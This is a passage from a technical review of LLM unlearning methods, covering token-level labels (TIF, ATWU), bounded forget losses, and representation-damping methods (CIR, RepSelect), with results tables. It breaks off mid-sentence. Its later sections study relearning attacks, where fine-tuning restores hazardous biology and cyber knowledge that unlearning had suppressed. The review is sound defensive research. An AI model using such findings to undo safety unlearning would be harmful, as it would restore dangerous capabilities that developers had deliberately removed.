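In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues hypothesised that the popular explanation of collapse explains why NPO lowers a model's utility. Their method, Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), sorts the words of each answer into "unwanted words" (forget-specific tokens) and "general words" (structural tokens), then trains on each group with a different loss.

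TIF can use either of two language models as the labeller. One is DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. TIF gives it the question and the answer with one word hidden, then labels that word structural if DistilBERT predicts it correctly and forget-specific if not. For example, one TOFU answer is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." DistilBERT correctly predicts "was" and "born" but predicts "Idi" and "Amin" for the author's first two names. TIF therefore labels the name forget-specific along with the city, although the name only repeats the question.

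ChatGPT instead follows written instructions, including a rule to mark an author's name only if the question asks for it. It marks only "Kuwait City, Kuwait". When it labelled the answers about two authors three times, any two sets of labels shared 87 to 91 per cent of their combined words. Its labels also led to better forgetting and higher utility than DistilBERT's.

### What good labels left unrepaired

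In their central test, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues made Llama 2 7B forget ten of the TOFU authors over ten passes, without a retain loss. NPO on whole answers reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the words ChatGPT had marked still reduced utility by 74 per cent, to about 0.2. Excluding the structural words from the penalty prevented only about 15 per cent of the loss.

The extended version of *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* gives the same comparison for other losses and for a smaller model. The table shows utility after unlearning. Before unlearning, utility was 0.76 for Llama 2 7B and 0.63 for Llama 3.2 3B.

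| Method | Llama 2, all words | Llama 2, marked words | Llama 3.2, all words | Llama 3.2, marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

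The strongest support for the token explanation comes from gradient ascent on Llama 2, where labels raised utility from zero to 0.57. But forget quality was only 0.01, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the same labels had almost no effect on the smaller model. In five of the six comparisons, adding a retain loss without labels preserved more utility than adding labels without a retain loss. With a retain loss, labels had no consistent effect on utility, but they did raise NPO's forget quality from 0.22 to 0.79 in Llama 2 and to 0.71 in Llama 3.2.

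To find out why the labels had preserved so little of NPO's utility, the researchers tracked the prediction loss on the structural words in the forget answers. The restricted version of NPO never penalised those words, yet their loss rose during training. Ordinary words can therefore lose probability without being penalised, which the popular explanation doesn't account for. This probably happens because a model uses overlapping internal representations for different words, so a change aimed at one also affects others.

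### Protecting words and lowering logits

TIF adds two losses to deal with the remaining damage. The preservation loss is ordinary training on the structural words of the forget answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in G} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $G$ is the set of positions that hold structural words. In the sentence about Odile Marrek, it trains the model to go on predicting "grew", "up" and "in" while another loss works against "Lisbon". Added to the restricted NPO, it kept the loss on structural words low and stable. Utility then fell much more slowly, with similar forget quality, but it still fell.

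Zhou, Qiang and colleagues next compared the model's predictions with those of the original model. The KL divergence was high on both forget and retained texts, even with the preservation loss. They suspected that NPO was at fault, because it can lower a token's probability by raising the logits of its rivals, which distorts the rest of the prediction. Their replacement acts on the logits of the forget-specific tokens alone:

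$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U}\big(z_t^{\text{ref}} - z_t^{\theta}\big)\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the set of forget-specific positions, and $z_t^{\text{ref}}$ and $z_t^{\theta}$ are the target token's logits before and during unlearning. If an answer has one such token and its logit has fallen by $d$, the push on that logit is $2/(1 + e^{\beta d})$. With $\beta$ at 0.32, the value chosen for this task, the push is 1 at the start, 0.34 after a fall of 5 units and 0.08 after a fall of 10. The push fades, as NPO's does, but it doesn't act directly on any other logit.

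Lowering only the target token's logit avoids much of the squeezing effect. In the example where "Lisbon" starts at 60 per cent, "Porto" at 30, and "Madrid" and "the" at 5 each, gradient ascent raised "Porto" to 98 per cent after five steps. If only the logit of "Lisbon" falls, the others keep their proportions, and "Porto" ends with 75 per cent while "Madrid" and "the" get 12.5 each. In a real model the logits share weights, so the others would not keep their proportions exactly. Softmax also depends only on differences between logits, so a model could reduce the loss without forgetting anything by lowering every logit at a position by the same amount. The good forget quality suggests that this did not happen on a large scale.

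With both additions, Llama 2 kept a utility of 0.67 and had a forget quality of 0.96. Plain NPO reached the same forget quality with a utility of 0.11. Labels alone raised NPO's utility by 0.10, and the two new losses raised it by another 0.46. On Llama 3.2, the full method kept a utility of 0.54. It was less successful on MUSE, whose forget sets are much larger, and needed a retain loss there to avoid collapse.

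These experiments do not include the logit loss applied to every word, so we cannot tell how much the labels still mattered once the loss had improved.

### Defining a token by the conflict it causes

Yüce and colleagues did vary labels and losses separately, while testing a selector of their own called Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU). Most selectors look at what kind of word a token is or how predictable it is. ATWU starts from the cost of forgetting it. For a set $A$ of forget tokens, they define the retain conflict as

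$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\Big[R(\theta) - R^{*} + \sum_{i \in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big)\Big],$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retain set, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest value a forget loss can take. The conflict is the smallest total of two costs, harm to retained text and forgetting left undone, that any setting of the weights could achieve. If some model can forget "Lisbon" and still predict retained text as well as possible, "Lisbon" has a conflict of zero. There may be no such model for "in", because the retained biographies also need "in" after "grew up". Training must then harm those biographies or leave "in" unforgotten, and either one costs something.

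Yüce and colleagues prove that this idea can recover the right tokens if forget-specific and structural tokens are clearly separated. They fix the share $\rho$ of tokens to penalise, then choose those tokens and the model's weights together to minimise the retain loss plus the forget loss on the chosen tokens. They assume that some model can forget all the forget-specific tokens with a total loss of at most $\varepsilon$, while forgetting even one structural token gives a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$, where $\delta > 0$. The best solution then contains no structural tokens if $\rho$ is no larger than the true share of forget-specific tokens, and exactly the forget-specific tokens if the two are equal.

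For any set of tokens of a given size, the lowest achievable loss is a constant plus the set's retain conflict. Choosing only forget-specific tokens gives a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, since dropping tokens from a set never raises its conflict. Including even one structural token gives a conflict of at least $\varepsilon + \delta$, so the best set contains no structural tokens. This proof requires a forget loss with a minimum, so it doesn't apply to plain gradient ascent.

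The separation assumption is demanding. A model that is optimal on retained text can leave a structural token unforgotten, so that token's conflict can't exceed the full range of the forget loss. For the loss below, that range is 0.37 at one typical setting, and the combined conflict of all the forget-specific tokens in the forget set must be smaller still. A very flexible model could also learn to avoid "in" after "Odile Marrek grew up" and nowhere else. "In" would then cause no conflict, and the theorem would give no way to distinguish it from "Lisbon". Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may fit the division only approximately, and someone still has to estimate $\rho$.

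### Learning the scores during unlearning

Computing the conflict exactly would require a full training run for every token. ATWU instead learns a score between 0 and 1 from the model's representation $h_t$ of each token,

$$g_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t),$$

where $w$ is a single vector of trainable weights. The vector starts at zero, which gives every token a score of 0.5. One extra term in the loss pulls the average score towards $\rho$, and another pushes each score towards 0 or 1. Training alternates between the two parts. The model takes five steps with the scorer fixed, and the scorer is then updated with the model fixed.

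The retain loss is constant while the model is fixed, so the conflict can affect the scorer only through changes already made to the model. Presumably the retain loss keeps restoring the probability of words such as "in" during the model's steps but lets that of "Lisbon" fall, and the scorer learns from the difference. An ablation supports this. When Yüce and colleagues trained a scorer on the original model and then froze it, net quality was 26.1, on a scale explained below, compared with 66.6 for the alternating version. A scorer from a finished run, frozen and reused on a fresh copy of the model, gave 71.6. Updating the scorer after every model step reduced the result to 31.1. These runs used an earlier version of the code, which scored about 10 points lower than the final version.

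ATWU builds on weighted gradient ascent, the bounded loss of Wang and colleagues:

$$\ell(p) = p^{\beta}\log p, \qquad \ell'(p) = p^{\beta - 1}\,(1 + \beta \log p).$$

The derivative is zero when $\log p = -1/\beta$, so the minimum is at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where the value is $-1/(e\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the minimum is −0.37 at a probability of 37 per cent. With $\beta = 0.4$, it is at a probability of about 8 per cent.

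On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues chose $\beta = 7$, which puts the formula's minimum at a probability of 87 per cent. A model that stopped there would still answer "Lisbon", but their models did forget. This is probably because training treats $p^{\beta}$ as a fixed weight within each step. The push to lower the probability then fades quickly but never reverses, so the model can pass the minimum.

### Varying the labels and the loss

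The ablation measures success using reworded versions of the original questions. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judges whether each answer gives the right information. The unlearned model fails a question about a forgotten author if any rewording draws out the fact. The testers also repeat each of these rewordings after a few questions and answers about retained authors, in case those prompt the model to recall the fact. For questions about retained authors, they average the results over the rewordings.

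Forgetting is the percentage fall in the forgotten authors' score, and damage is the percentage fall in the retained authors' score. Net quality is forgetting minus damage, with a minimum of zero. The forgetting score is unrelated to TOFU's forget quality. With the full ATWU method on a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the forgotten authors' score fell from 93.1 to 14.5, or 84.4 per cent. The retained authors' score fell from 43.0 to 40.3, or 6.3 per cent, so net quality was 78.1.

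Yüce and colleagues then tested each set of labels with each loss on the same model. The goal was to make it forget 20 TOFU authors, and every run included a retain loss. The "correct" labels are the ones that came with TIF.

| Tokens penalised | Forget loss | Forgetting | Damage | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Plain ascent | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Correct labels | Plain ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
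| All | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |

Correct labels alone added about 15 points to net quality, and the bounded loss alone added about 17. Together they added 61, nearly twice the sum. Gradient ascent with correct labels did no better than a bounded loss that penalised every token. Correct labels alone solved only a small part of the problem here, whereas they should have solved most of it if the popular explanation were right. The result also counts against the opposite view, that only the loss matters, because adding correct labels more than doubled the net quality of the bounded loss.

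The gain in forgetting is surprising, because the damage column alone would suggest two separate, roughly additive improvements. One possible reason is that an unbounded loss allows only a light penalty before it does harm. When Yüce and colleagues tuned each method, the best setting for gradient ascent gave the forget loss a weight of 0.12 and the retain loss 0.80. For weighted gradient ascent the weights were 1.16 and 0.79, though its forget loss also shrinks as tokens become unlikely. With correct labels and a loss that shrinks in this way, training can heavily penalise the few words that matter.

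General ability did not collapse in any of the table's four cells. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original 45.1 per cent, and a judge preferred the unlearned models' answers to general requests at least as often as the original model's. The ablation therefore shows what makes unlearning precise once a retain loss and careful tuning have prevented collapse. Each cell is a single run on a small model, so the two-point gap between 39.5 and 41.5 means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. The judge agreed with people on about 96 per cent of 440 answers, and ChatGPT produced the "correct" labels.

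Two other groups found smaller gains from combining token selection with a bounded loss. Wu and Zhou measured extraction strength on retained text in Qwen3-8B. It was 0.45 after gradient ascent, 0.66 with token selection, 0.58 with the bounded loss and 0.69 with both. In Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.20, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.36 in the same order. In both models, each change alone produced at least half of the combined gain. But their selector is a heuristic that always picks the top fifth of tokens, and extraction strength doesn't detect whether a model can still state a supposedly forgotten fact in other words.

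Yang and colleagues, who used hand-made labels, also saw a modest benefit. In Llama 2, extraction strength on retained text was 0.41 with importance weights, 0.39 with saturation weights and 0.43 with the product of the two. Important tokens got only about twice the weight of the rest, so structural tokens still received much of the penalty. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a mild preference for the right tokens, whereas Yüce and colleagues penalised only the tokens they selected.

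### Better labels, same loss

A selector can identify the right tokens and still produce poor unlearning. Yüce and colleagues compared several selectors with the TIF labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen forget-specific token scores higher than a randomly chosen structural token from the same text. Random guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect selector gets 100. They also ran each selector on the 20-author task.

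| Selector | AUROC | Forget loss | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned assistants | 54–63 | Plain ascent | 27.2 |
| Low log-probability (SEUL) | 54–63 | Plain ascent | 35.6 |
| Two n-gram assistants | 54–63 | Plain ascent | 39.7 |
| Entropy (ETW) | 67–68 | Plain ascent | 39.4 |
| Nouns | 67–68 | Distillation | 35.4 |
| Saturation (weighted gradient ascent) | 33 | Bounded | 41.5 |
| Importance (SatImp) | 67–68 | Bounded | 60.7 |
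| ATWU | 75 | Modified bounded | 78.1 |

With plain gradient ascent, no selector scored above 40. Correct labels scored 39.5, about the same as entropy, so better labels had stopped helping, although they made a large difference with a bounded loss.

Saturation has the lowest AUROC because it gives the most weight to likely tokens, which are usually structural. It is worse than random at identifying the words that carry the secret, and reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 67 per cent, about the same as importance. Weighted gradient ascent still beat every plain-ascent method in the table. Its advantage must therefore come from reducing the penalty on each token as that token becomes less likely, rather than from its choice of tokens.

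How well the noun selector compares with ATWU depends heavily on the measure of success. By extraction strength, it separated forgotten from retained text almost as well, with a gap of 0.712 compared with ATWU's 0.717. But its net quality was less than half of ATWU's, because the judge still found facts the model was meant to forget in its answers to reworded questions.

ATWU's lead depends on a change to the loss as well as on its scores. With the ordinary bounded loss, the learned scores reached 58.5, slightly below SatImp. Yüce and colleagues gained the other 20 points by changing the exponent from $\beta$ to $\beta g_t$. They describe this as a smoother, weaker update for tokens with uncertain scores. But a probability below 1 gets larger when its exponent gets smaller, so at the same score the modified loss gives the token more weight. For a token with a score of 0.3 and a probability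 of 10 per cent, with $\beta$ at 7, the factor $p^{\beta g}$ is about 0.008, compared with 0.0000001 for $p^{\beta}$. The change probably helps by letting training continue on tokens that would get almost no weight under the ordinary loss. Forgetting rose from 61.9 to 84.4, and damage rose from 3.4 to 6.3.

### What careful tuning changes

Much of the reported difference between unlearning methods may come from uneven tuning. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials for each method on the small TOFU model, then readjusted the learning rate for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows results for the larger model after it was trained to forget 20 authors. Text variety is RWKU's fluency measure, and low values mean repetitive output. The win rate is the share of general requests on which a judge preferred the unlearned model, with ties counting half.

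| Method | Damage | Net quality | MMLU | Text variety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 17.3 | 22.4 | 66.1 | 545 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 44.5 | 64.3 | 533 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 5.0 | 43.0 | 66.2 | 551 | 48.5 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 4.8 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 550 | 60.0 |
| SimNPO | 6.5 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 541 | 50.5 |
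| SatImp | 3.0 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 549 | 53.5 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | 9.6 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 |
| ATWU | 3.5 | 91.7 | 66.5 | 558 | 58.0 |

No method, including gradient ascent on every token, lowered the MMLU score by much more than two points. Under these conditions, penalising ordinary words did not noticeably harm broad knowledge.

JensUn's results show that MMLU can miss damage to a model's writing. Its net quality was second only to ATWU's, and MMLU fell by just 1.3 points, but its text became highly repetitive and it won only 11 per cent of comparisons. Singh and colleagues had reported stable quality for the same method. The tuning may explain the difference, because it selected settings by extraction strength, which doesn't measure fluency on other topics. When the researchers tuned JensUn for RWKU, its text was almost as varied as normal.

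RMU is the strongest counterexample to the claim that unlearning needs token labels. It changes internal activations across the forget text without selecting words, yet it did less damage than any other method and finished within six points of ATWU. In earlier comparisons on TOFU, Wang and colleagues ranked it below several preference-based methods. Yüce and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to having tuned the settings specific to RMU, especially the layer it changes.

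ATWU also needs enough forget text to train its scorer. When the one-billion-parameter model had to forget only two authors, ATWU's net quality was 29.5, compared with 72.2 for DPO, which trains the model to prefer a substitute answer.

The advantage of token selection was smaller on RWKU, where the model had to forget ten real people. Yüce and colleagues used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained it on paragraphs about those people instead of questions and answers. ATWU had a net quality of 58.7, compared with 51.9 for weighted gradient ascent and 45.2 for plain ascent with a retain loss. Adding learned token scores to other losses raised NPO from 8.5 to 18.9 and SimNPO from 22.1 to 37.8, but both stayed well below weighted gradient ascent, which used no learned scores.

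MMLU scores again barely changed. The damage to knowledge that the model should have kept was much greater, at 36.7 per cent after plain ascent and 26.1 per cent after weighted gradient ascent. ATWU, which combines a bounded loss, a retain loss and learned token scores, reduced it only to 22.7 per cent, still more than half of the damage from plain ascent.

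## Why does unlearning one fact weaken other facts?

Training a model's weights to suppress one fact also changes its response to every input with a similar internal representation, even if the loss penalises only the word that states the fact.

Most of a language model's weights belong to layers that multiply a vector of input activations, $a$, by a weight matrix, $W$. For each token, training computes an output gradient, $g$, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

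$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}.$$

Each term in the sum is an outer product, a table with $g_i a_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. If the layer later receives a different input, $a'$, its output shifts by

$$\Delta W\, a' = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,(a_t \cdot a').$$

The size of the shift depends on the dot product $a_t \cdot a'$, which is large when the two inputs have similar activations.

In a simplified example, the fact about Odile Marrek's home town produces the activations (3, 1, 0), and the corresponding fact about another author produces (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate might represent what the two sentences share, such as the expectation of a city, while the other two identify the authors. The target fact's activations have a dot product of 10 with themselves and 9 with the other fact's activations, so the update affects the other fact 90 per cent as strongly as the target fact.

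Suppose training sets the shared first coordinate to zero before computing the update, which leaves (0, 1, 0). The dot product with the other author's activations is now 0, so the update no longer affects that author. But the dot product with the target's activations is only 1, a tenth of what it was, so the step must be ten times as large to have the same effect. In a real model, the larger step would also magnify any overlap the filter missed.

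A shift in the output harms the other fact only if it raises that fact's loss, so the output gradients matter too. For one token from each fact, the similarity of the two weight updates is a product of two similarities:

$$\cos(g a^{\top},\, g' a'^{\top}) = \cos(g, g')\,\cos(a, a').$$

When each fact is a single token prediction, the cosine similarity between their updates to a weight matrix is the similarity of the matrix's inputs multiplied by the similarity of the gradients at its output. If both are 0.9, the updates have a similarity of 0.81. If either is close to zero, a small step for one fact barely affects the other through that matrix.

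### Paris and Madrid

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) measured this overlap in a real model. They penalised only the answer in "The capital of France is Paris" and found that the update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as much as it weakened the Paris fact. A perfect token selector would have picked the same word, so better selection can't prevent this kind of spillover.

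The 84 per cent is a similarity between gradients, not a measured loss of knowledge. Sondej and Yang computed the weight update for each sentence, using a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and took the cosine of the angle between the two updates, but they did not run any unlearning. Even for a very small step, the cosine equals the rise in loss on Madrid relative to Paris only if the two gradients have the same length. If the gradient for Madrid were half as long as the one for Paris, the loss on Madrid would rise only 42 per cent as much as the loss on Paris.

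They compared the Paris update with updates for many other sentences, including translations:

| Sentence | Similarity to the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

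The update that unlearns a fact in English overlaps far more with a different fact in the same sentence pattern than with the same fact in Portuguese. It seems to depend at least as much on wording as on meaning, so a model trained to forget a fact about Paris in English could also forget one about Madrid, yet still know the Paris fact in Portuguese.

Sondej and Yang report that unlearning a fact left incorrect facts largely unaffected. They don't explain why, but the product rule suggests a reason. A false sentence can have activations similar to those of a true one because it uses the same pattern. However, the model has no stored association that produces the false answer, so the output gradient for that answer probably points in a different direction. The product would then be small despite the similar activations.

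### Projecting out what the texts have in common

One remedy is to avoid changing the weights that matter for other facts. Sondej and Yang tried this on the Paris update, using "The capital of Italy is Rome" to judge which changes would do harm and cancelling them. They then compared the remaining damage to the Madrid fact with the effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", which unlearning should also suppress. The damage was 33 per cent of that effect when they cancelled changes to individual weights, and 5 per cent when they cancelled those to whole rows and columns of the matrix.

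The update is an outer product, so each column corresponds to one input activation and each row to one output gradient. The overlap between two facts therefore forms stripes across the matrix. The pattern within a stripe varies from fact to fact, so the Italian example was a poor predictor of individual weights.

Deleting rows and columns is still crude, because networks often use one coordinate for several unrelated features. What two texts have in common is usually a direction that mixes many coordinates. Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), finds such directions by principal component analysis. It collects the input activations of a layer over the whole forget set, computes their mean and the directions along which they vary most, and removes both from each activation:

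$$a' = a - (a\cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the direction of the mean and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the top principal components. CIR filters the output gradients the same way, then builds the weight update from the two filtered vectors. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found similar results for any number between 12 and 48.

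The method assumes that a direction common to many forget texts represents something general. This is reasonable when the forget set contains hundreds of separate biology facts, because the texts share a topic and grammar but not the specific information to be removed. The assumption is less safe when all the texts concern one person, because the common direction may represent that person. Sondej and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common across training texts.

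CIR can work with any forget loss. Sondej and Yang paired it with one that acts on the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, where researchers had earlier located much of a model's factual knowledge. The loss pushes each block's output on forget text towards a right angle with its original output. They also wrote short forget sentences with little unnecessary text and found that this greatly reduced the damage, which fits the popular explanation of collapse.

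They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with selected WMDP questions, stopping each run once the prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. They allowed the rival methods 3 per cent, because at 0.1 per cent none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point. They then retrained each model on some of the hazardous facts and tested it on others, to see whether the forgotten knowledge returned. Afterwards, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best rival on biology questions and 30 times on cyber questions. The ratios are large mainly because the rivals achieved almost nothing. A factor of 80 means the best rival's lasting reduction on biology was about one percentage point at most.

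Sondej and Yang found that the intervention worked best in layers 6 to 12 out of 32, while the G-effect study found the most harm to retained text in the first eleven layers. Sondej and Yang were looking for the layers where a fixed amount of damage produced the most lasting forgetting, and these need not be the layers where ordinary unlearning does the most harm.

### Where ordinary updates go

In *RepSelect* (2026), accepted for the EACL 2027 conference, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi examined these common directions more closely. They took the principal components of the activations that hazardous biology sentences produce in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how much the activations from ordinary biology text vary along the same directions. Both of the CIR study's authors also worked on *RepSelect*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

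They report that the top 50 directions carry 36 per cent of the variance of the retained text. This is probably a share of the variance along the 400 directions they analysed and not of the total, because their own breakdown gives the top 100 only about 14 per cent of the total:

| Directions, ranked by forget-text variance | Share of forget-text variance | Share of retained-text variance | Ratio |
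|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

To interpret a direction, the researchers passed it through the model's output layer and looked at which tokens scored highest. For several top directions these were broad topic words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and for one they were the function words "the", "a" and "in". An update along a direction like that one can disrupt function words throughout the model's writing, whether or not the loss penalises them. The lower directions did not correspond to readable tokens, but the sentences that activated them most strongly tended to be about narrow technical details.

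Sondej and colleagues conclude that unlearning should avoid the top directions because they are shared with retained text. The table only partly supports this. Each of the top ten directions carries more than ten times as much retained variance as each of the last hundred, so changing one can do more harm. But the ratio column shows that the top directions are also the most characteristic of the forget text. Variance alone is therefore not enough to decide which directions are best to change, and the case for avoiding the top ones depends on the results of training that avoids them.

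Ordinary unlearning methods concentrate their updates on the top directions. The analysis covered 400 directions. Of the part of each update that lay within them, four standard methods, including NPO and SimNPO, put 33 to 41 per cent into the top 50, compared with 12.5 per cent for an even spread. RepSelect put about 6 per cent there. On a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the standard methods put 50 to 62 per cent into the top 50 and RepSelect about 4 per cent.

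### How RepSelect damps the shared directions

CIR removes the common directions completely, whereas RepSelect shrinks them in proportion to their strength. It adds up the weight gradients over the forget set and decomposes the sum into directions $v_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, called singular values. Each activation then becomes

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i,$$

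where $\langle a, v_i\rangle$ is the dot product, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the top $k$ singular values, and $k$ is normally 512. The formula multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its component, the weakest keeps all of it, and anything outside the top 512 directions stays the same.

If the shared first coordinate in the two-author example is ten times as strong as $\lambda_{\min}$ and the other two need no damping, the activations (3, 1, 0) become (0.3, 1, 0). The effect is then 1.9 on the target and 0.9 on the other author, so the spillover falls from 90 to 47 per cent. RepSelect also damps the output gradients, which have the same singular values, so the damping factor is in effect squared. The shared coordinate is then reduced to a hundredth of its original value, and the spillover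 falls to 8 per cent.

RepSelect makes a single pass through the forget set and then one update. Before the pass, it trains a small temporary adapter on the forget texts so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour while the gradients are computed. The adapter made little difference for hazardous facts but helped with tendencies such as flattery, which the model often does not show by default.

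To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues set the same limit on disruption for each. They stopped training when the KL divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages exceeded 0.01. They then fine-tuned the models on related hazardous text and measured the probability of the forgotten answers. On biology questions, the probability was 16.8 per cent for the original Llama model after the same fine-tuning, 14.8 per cent with NPO and 3.8 per cent with RepSelect. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best other method.

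Unlearning the biology facts with RepSelect lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in the three models. The drop was this small mostly because the budget stops any method before it does much harm. When Sondej and colleagues relaxed the budget on Llama, MMLU accuracy with the other methods stayed between 68 and 72 per cent, close to the original 71.3 per cent. With RepSelect, it fell to 61.4 per cent at a budget of 0.1 and to 49.4 per cent at 0.3. RepSelect makes a model forget much more than the other methods do within a small budget, but it can damage the model badly when the budget is larger.

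Two interventions give more direct evidence about the directions. Without any damping, the same procedure failed to unlearn within the budget. When the researchers confined the update to one band of directions at a time, the lower bands generally produced more forgetting, and later training reversed less of it. In a Qwen model unlearning text about animal abuse, however, the upper bands produced more forgetting at first, but it was easier to reverse.

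Sondej and colleagues now recommend finding the directions from retained text instead of forget text and dividing by the squares of the singular values. With squared values, switching to retained text made little difference for hazardous facts but helped when the targets were ten famous people. On the Qwen model, the probability of the forgotten answers after retraining was 23.8 per cent with directions from retained text and 37.5 per cent with directions from forget text. One would expect this if the forget passages describe the same people, because damping their common directions would then also protect some of the target knowledge.

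### Training models with less overlap

CIR and RepSelect change the unlearning method and leave the model's representations as they are. If overlap causes the damage, the same method should do less harm to a model whose representations overlap less. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six small models of 254 million parameters each, trained on English Wikipedia. Their paper shares no authors with the CIR and RepSelect studies.

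For part of the training, the researchers let biology articles update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. They switched these off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The six models were trained this way for between 0 and 100 per cent of their steps. The larger that share, the further apart the representations of biology and other topics were, by three different measures.

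Wybitul and colleagues then made every model forget biology with three methods and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With weighted gradient ascent and with RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on retained text as the ordinary model. With the third method, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values, their loss was 1.3 times smaller, which is within the margin of error. On neighbouring topics such as medicine and chemistry, the difference was again fourfold with weighted gradient ascent, but there was no clear pattern with RMU.

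This is the best causal evidence that shared representations increase the damage, because the texts and the unlearning methods stayed the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't completely isolate the effect of overlap. Their training also concentrated biology knowledge in a few known places, which may have made it easier to remove for reasons unrelated to overlap.

### Why the damage is easy to undo

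Further training tends to undo forgetting that depends on shared representations. In the example of the two authors, suppose that unlearning lowers one of the layer's outputs by 1 for Odile Marrek and therefore by 0.9 for the other author. Someone then trains the model on the other author's biography until that author's output is back to normal. This training adds a multiple of (3, 0, 1) to the weights, which raises the output for Odile Marrek by 90 per cent of 0.9, or 0.81. It therefore reverses about four fifths of the unlearning, although her name never appeared in the new training text.

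If the update had avoided the shared coordinate, the other author's output would not have changed, so later training would have nothing to repair and Odile Marrek's fact would stay suppressed. This protection is weaker if the new training text contains other facts the model has unlearned. Ordinary training repairs those facts partly through the shared coordinate, which helps restore Marrek's fact too.

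RepSelect's results fit this pattern. On Llama, the probability of the forgotten biology answers was 2.0 per cent after unlearning. Training on ordinary biology text raised it only to 2.1 per cent, while training on other hazardous facts that the model had unlearned raised it to 3.8 per cent. Sondej and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned on forget data, 34 per cent of the analysed update was in the top 50 directions, about the same share as for the standard unlearning methods. Later training therefore tends to change the same directions that those methods changed.

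Sondej and Yang saw a link between damage and reversibility in 50 runs with variants of CIR. In each run, they recorded the accuracy on hazardous questions when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Later retraining usually reversed the forgetting that happened after this point, but it could not raise accuracy above the recorded level. However, they chose the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, and all the runs used one model and one set of questions.

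Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the same problem independently. They measured how far representations moved along each principal component during unlearning, and how much of that movement later training reversed. Unlearning mostly moved the components with the highest variance, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the movement along them. In their simplified theory, the fraction recovered along component $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

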